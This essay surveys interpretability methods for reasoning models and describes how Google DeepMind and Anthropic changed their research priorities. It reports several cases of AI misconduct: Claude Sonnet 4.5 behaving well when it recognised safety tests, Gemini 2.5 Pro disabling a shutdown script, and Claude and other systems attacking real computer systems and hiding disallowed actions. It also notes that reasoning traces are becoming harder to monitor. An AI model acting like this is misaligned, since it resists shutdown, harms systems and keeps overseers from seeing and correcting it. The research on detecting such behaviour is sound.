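An attribution graph explains one token. Suppose a model spends a page adding up a bill, writes "so the total is 95", and ends with "The answer is 95". A graph for the last token would mostly show attention heads copying "95" from the line above. The model did the addition earlier, and may have decided which numbers to add even earlier.

Making a graph for each of 5,000 tokens, at two hours each, would take a researcher 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Joining the graphs is also difficult because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and gradients can't pass through that choice. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) gives this random choice as a reason standard techniques often fail on reasoning models.

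Some methods therefore use whole sentences as their units. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by resampling. The researcher cuts the reasoning off just before the sentence, lets the model continue many times, and compares the final answers with those it gives when the sentence is kept. If 80 of 100 continuations reach the right answer with the sentence, and 30 of 100 do when the model writes something different there, the sentence raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. *Thought Anchors* also looks for attention heads that focus on particular earlier sentences, and blocks attention to a sentence to see which later ones change.

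Resampling needs no access to the model's activations, but it takes a lot of compute. Sampling 100 continuations for each of 200 sentences means generating 20,000 partial solutions. Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's importance, because the same point may appear a few lines later in the new continuation, much as backup heads compensate for an ablated one.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. According to Google DeepMind, which supervised the project, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token of the reasoning model's text. Large differences were rare and mostly came at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back to correct an earlier step. Once such a sentence had started, the base model could continue it fairly well. This suggested that reasoning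 training mainly teaches the model when to backtrack.

To test this, they let the base model write the solution and used the reasoning model only to detect when to backtrack. At those points they added a steering vector, a direction that pushes the activations towards a chosen behaviour. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This suggests where to look for a backtracking circuit, though it doesn't identify one. Making graphs only for the first tokens of 20 backtracking sentences would take a researcher about 40 hours instead of 10,000.

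Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, apply sparse autoencoders to averages over a whole turn of a conversation. An average can show which features were common in a long answer, but it loses their order, so it can't show which step led to which.

### What researchers have done with large models

Circuit tracing has been useful on one commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling as a lightweight model when they published in March 2025. Most attribution graphs made outside Anthropic have been of much smaller models.

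In the preprint *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report circuits in much larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Their method merges related features into groups, and those groups into larger ones. A second neural network predicts which groups belong to the circuit, and the method then examines individual features only within those groups. They report that the circuits preserved 82 to 97 percent of the models' accuracy on algorithmic tasks.

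There are several reasons to be cautious about this claim:

- The score compares only overall accuracy, which a circuit can match while making different mistakes.
- They compare their search time with that of testing every possible subgraph. Nobody searches that way. ACDC tests each edge once, and attribution patching needs only a few passes.
- Their "cross-layer transcoder" reconstructs each layer's activations from themselves and predicts the next layer's features. This is closer to a series of linked SAEs than to Anthropic's CLT, and it avoids the quadratic growth in decoders by not writing to every later layer.
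- They acknowledge that using the same ablations to find a circuit and to validate it is circular.

The preprint is therefore some evidence that a search can run at this size, but not that it finds the right circuits.

Much of the other work on commercial models has used simpler tools. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing safety tests had fallen to zero. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They could do this without knowing which circuit recognises a test. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

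Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Sonnet 4.5 represents concepts of emotions and that these representations causally influence its outputs, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's research posts.

### Reading activations without tracing a circuit

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is a more elaborate version of the logit lens. Before applying the unembedding matrix, it estimates how the remaining layers would transform the activation:

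readout = W_U J_ℓ h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and J_ℓ is an average Jacobian. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives how much each entry of the final activation changes when each entry of h_ℓ changes slightly. On the Dallas prompt, a good readout from a middle layer would include "Texas", although the model never writes that word.

Averaging is a problem because the gradients at some token positions are very noisy. Suppose an entry of the Jacobian is 2 at nine positions and −38 at a tenth. The average is −2, so the lens gets the sign wrong even though the entry is positive at nine of the ten positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, calculate a separate Jacobian for each group, and learn how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. They also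 change how the backward pass assigns influence and filter out irrelevant tokens.

On their tests, this "J++ lens" revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Both versions still use one matrix per layer for every prompt, so they can miss ways the model uses an activation only in unusual contexts. Both also describe activations with single tokens, which are poorly suited to expressing an idea such as "the user is probably testing me". As with the logit lens, a readout of "Texas" doesn't show that the model used that concept.

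Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid the single-token limit by describing an activation in sentences. One part, the verbaliser, turns the activation into text, and another turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must carry much of the information in the original.

A description can be false even when the reconstruction closely matches the original activation. The two parts could learn a private code in which "a French politician" stands for Merkel, and the reconstruction would still be accurate. The verbaliser could also add a plausible sentence that has no effect on the reconstruction. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of recent changes in the field, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the verbaliser can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal.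 This is a serious weakness in a tool for catching misbehaviour, because an invented motive may be easier to believe than an invented fact about Merkel. Deleting one claim from the text and rebuilding the activation would at least show whether that claim mattered to the reconstruction.

Researchers can also avoid training a dictionary by using the model's own neurons, which may be easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open models, based on automatic descriptions, Jacobian lens readouts and the passages that activated the neurons most. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models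 about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine models that others had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity information, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the information instead of removing it.

### Two changes of priority

Google DeepMind announced in its post that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, and Arthur Conmy, who co-developed ACDC, helped write the post.

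Some of their reasons are technical. They are disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. SAEs and similar methods leave a large error that shows no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes causal tests hard to interpret. Models designed to be easy to interpret don't seem to be getting cheap enough to replace leading models. Most existing techniques also work badly on the behaviour that matters most now, which involves large models, long reasoning and external tools.

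Their other reasons concern the best use of researchers' time. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Tracing a circuit would have taken far more time and might have added little.

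On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is the need to investigate why Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

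Another reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a worse guide to what a model is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simple method that worked on Gemini depends on the model writing down what matters. If models do this less often, looking inside them becomes more valuable, though a lens or a probe may still be enough.

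These changes of priority are weak evidence about whether circuit analysis can scale, because a team could expect it to work on the largest models in ten years and still prefer a probe that works this month. Google DeepMind describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and says an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere, but it explicitly doesn't claim that the work is useless or should stop.

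The technical problems are better evidence of a limit, but they don't establish one either. Anthropic's CLT for Haiku had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the one for its 18-layer research model, despite having three times as many features. That is a bad sign, but two models are too few to show a trend. A better test would train transcoders on several sizes of one model family, increase their training budget in proportion to the model's, and check whether the graphs explain less as the models grow.

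### The case for continuing

Critics of the change argue that it rewards the wrong work. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, interpretability methods have extra overhead, but practical tests compare them with methods that avoid it by not looking inside the model. Research then survives if it wins the comparison, even if it explains little. Google DeepMind would reply that researchers can test understanding directly, for example by training a hidden goal into a model and asking others to find it.

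A commenter in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected use, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would prove useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the change and called the outcome foreseeable. Examples like Newton and Darwin don't settle how to choose research, because they leave out researchers who followed their curiosity and found nothing.

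Google DeepMind accepts that SAEs are good at revealing things nobody thought to look for. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on the problem, so the work could continue even if one or two laboratories change direction.

Automation could speed up the work more than extra staff would. AI agents can already carry out some interpretability investigations, and thousands could read graphs at once. Circuit analysis suits automation better than many research problems do because an agent can test its explanation with interventions such as the swap from Texas to California. An agent could also repeat the search with new prompts and look for rival circuits, which people often skip because it takes so long. But faster reading would not reduce the compute needed to train a CLT, and an agent working from a graph with missing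 steps could produce wrong explanations much faster than a person could check them.
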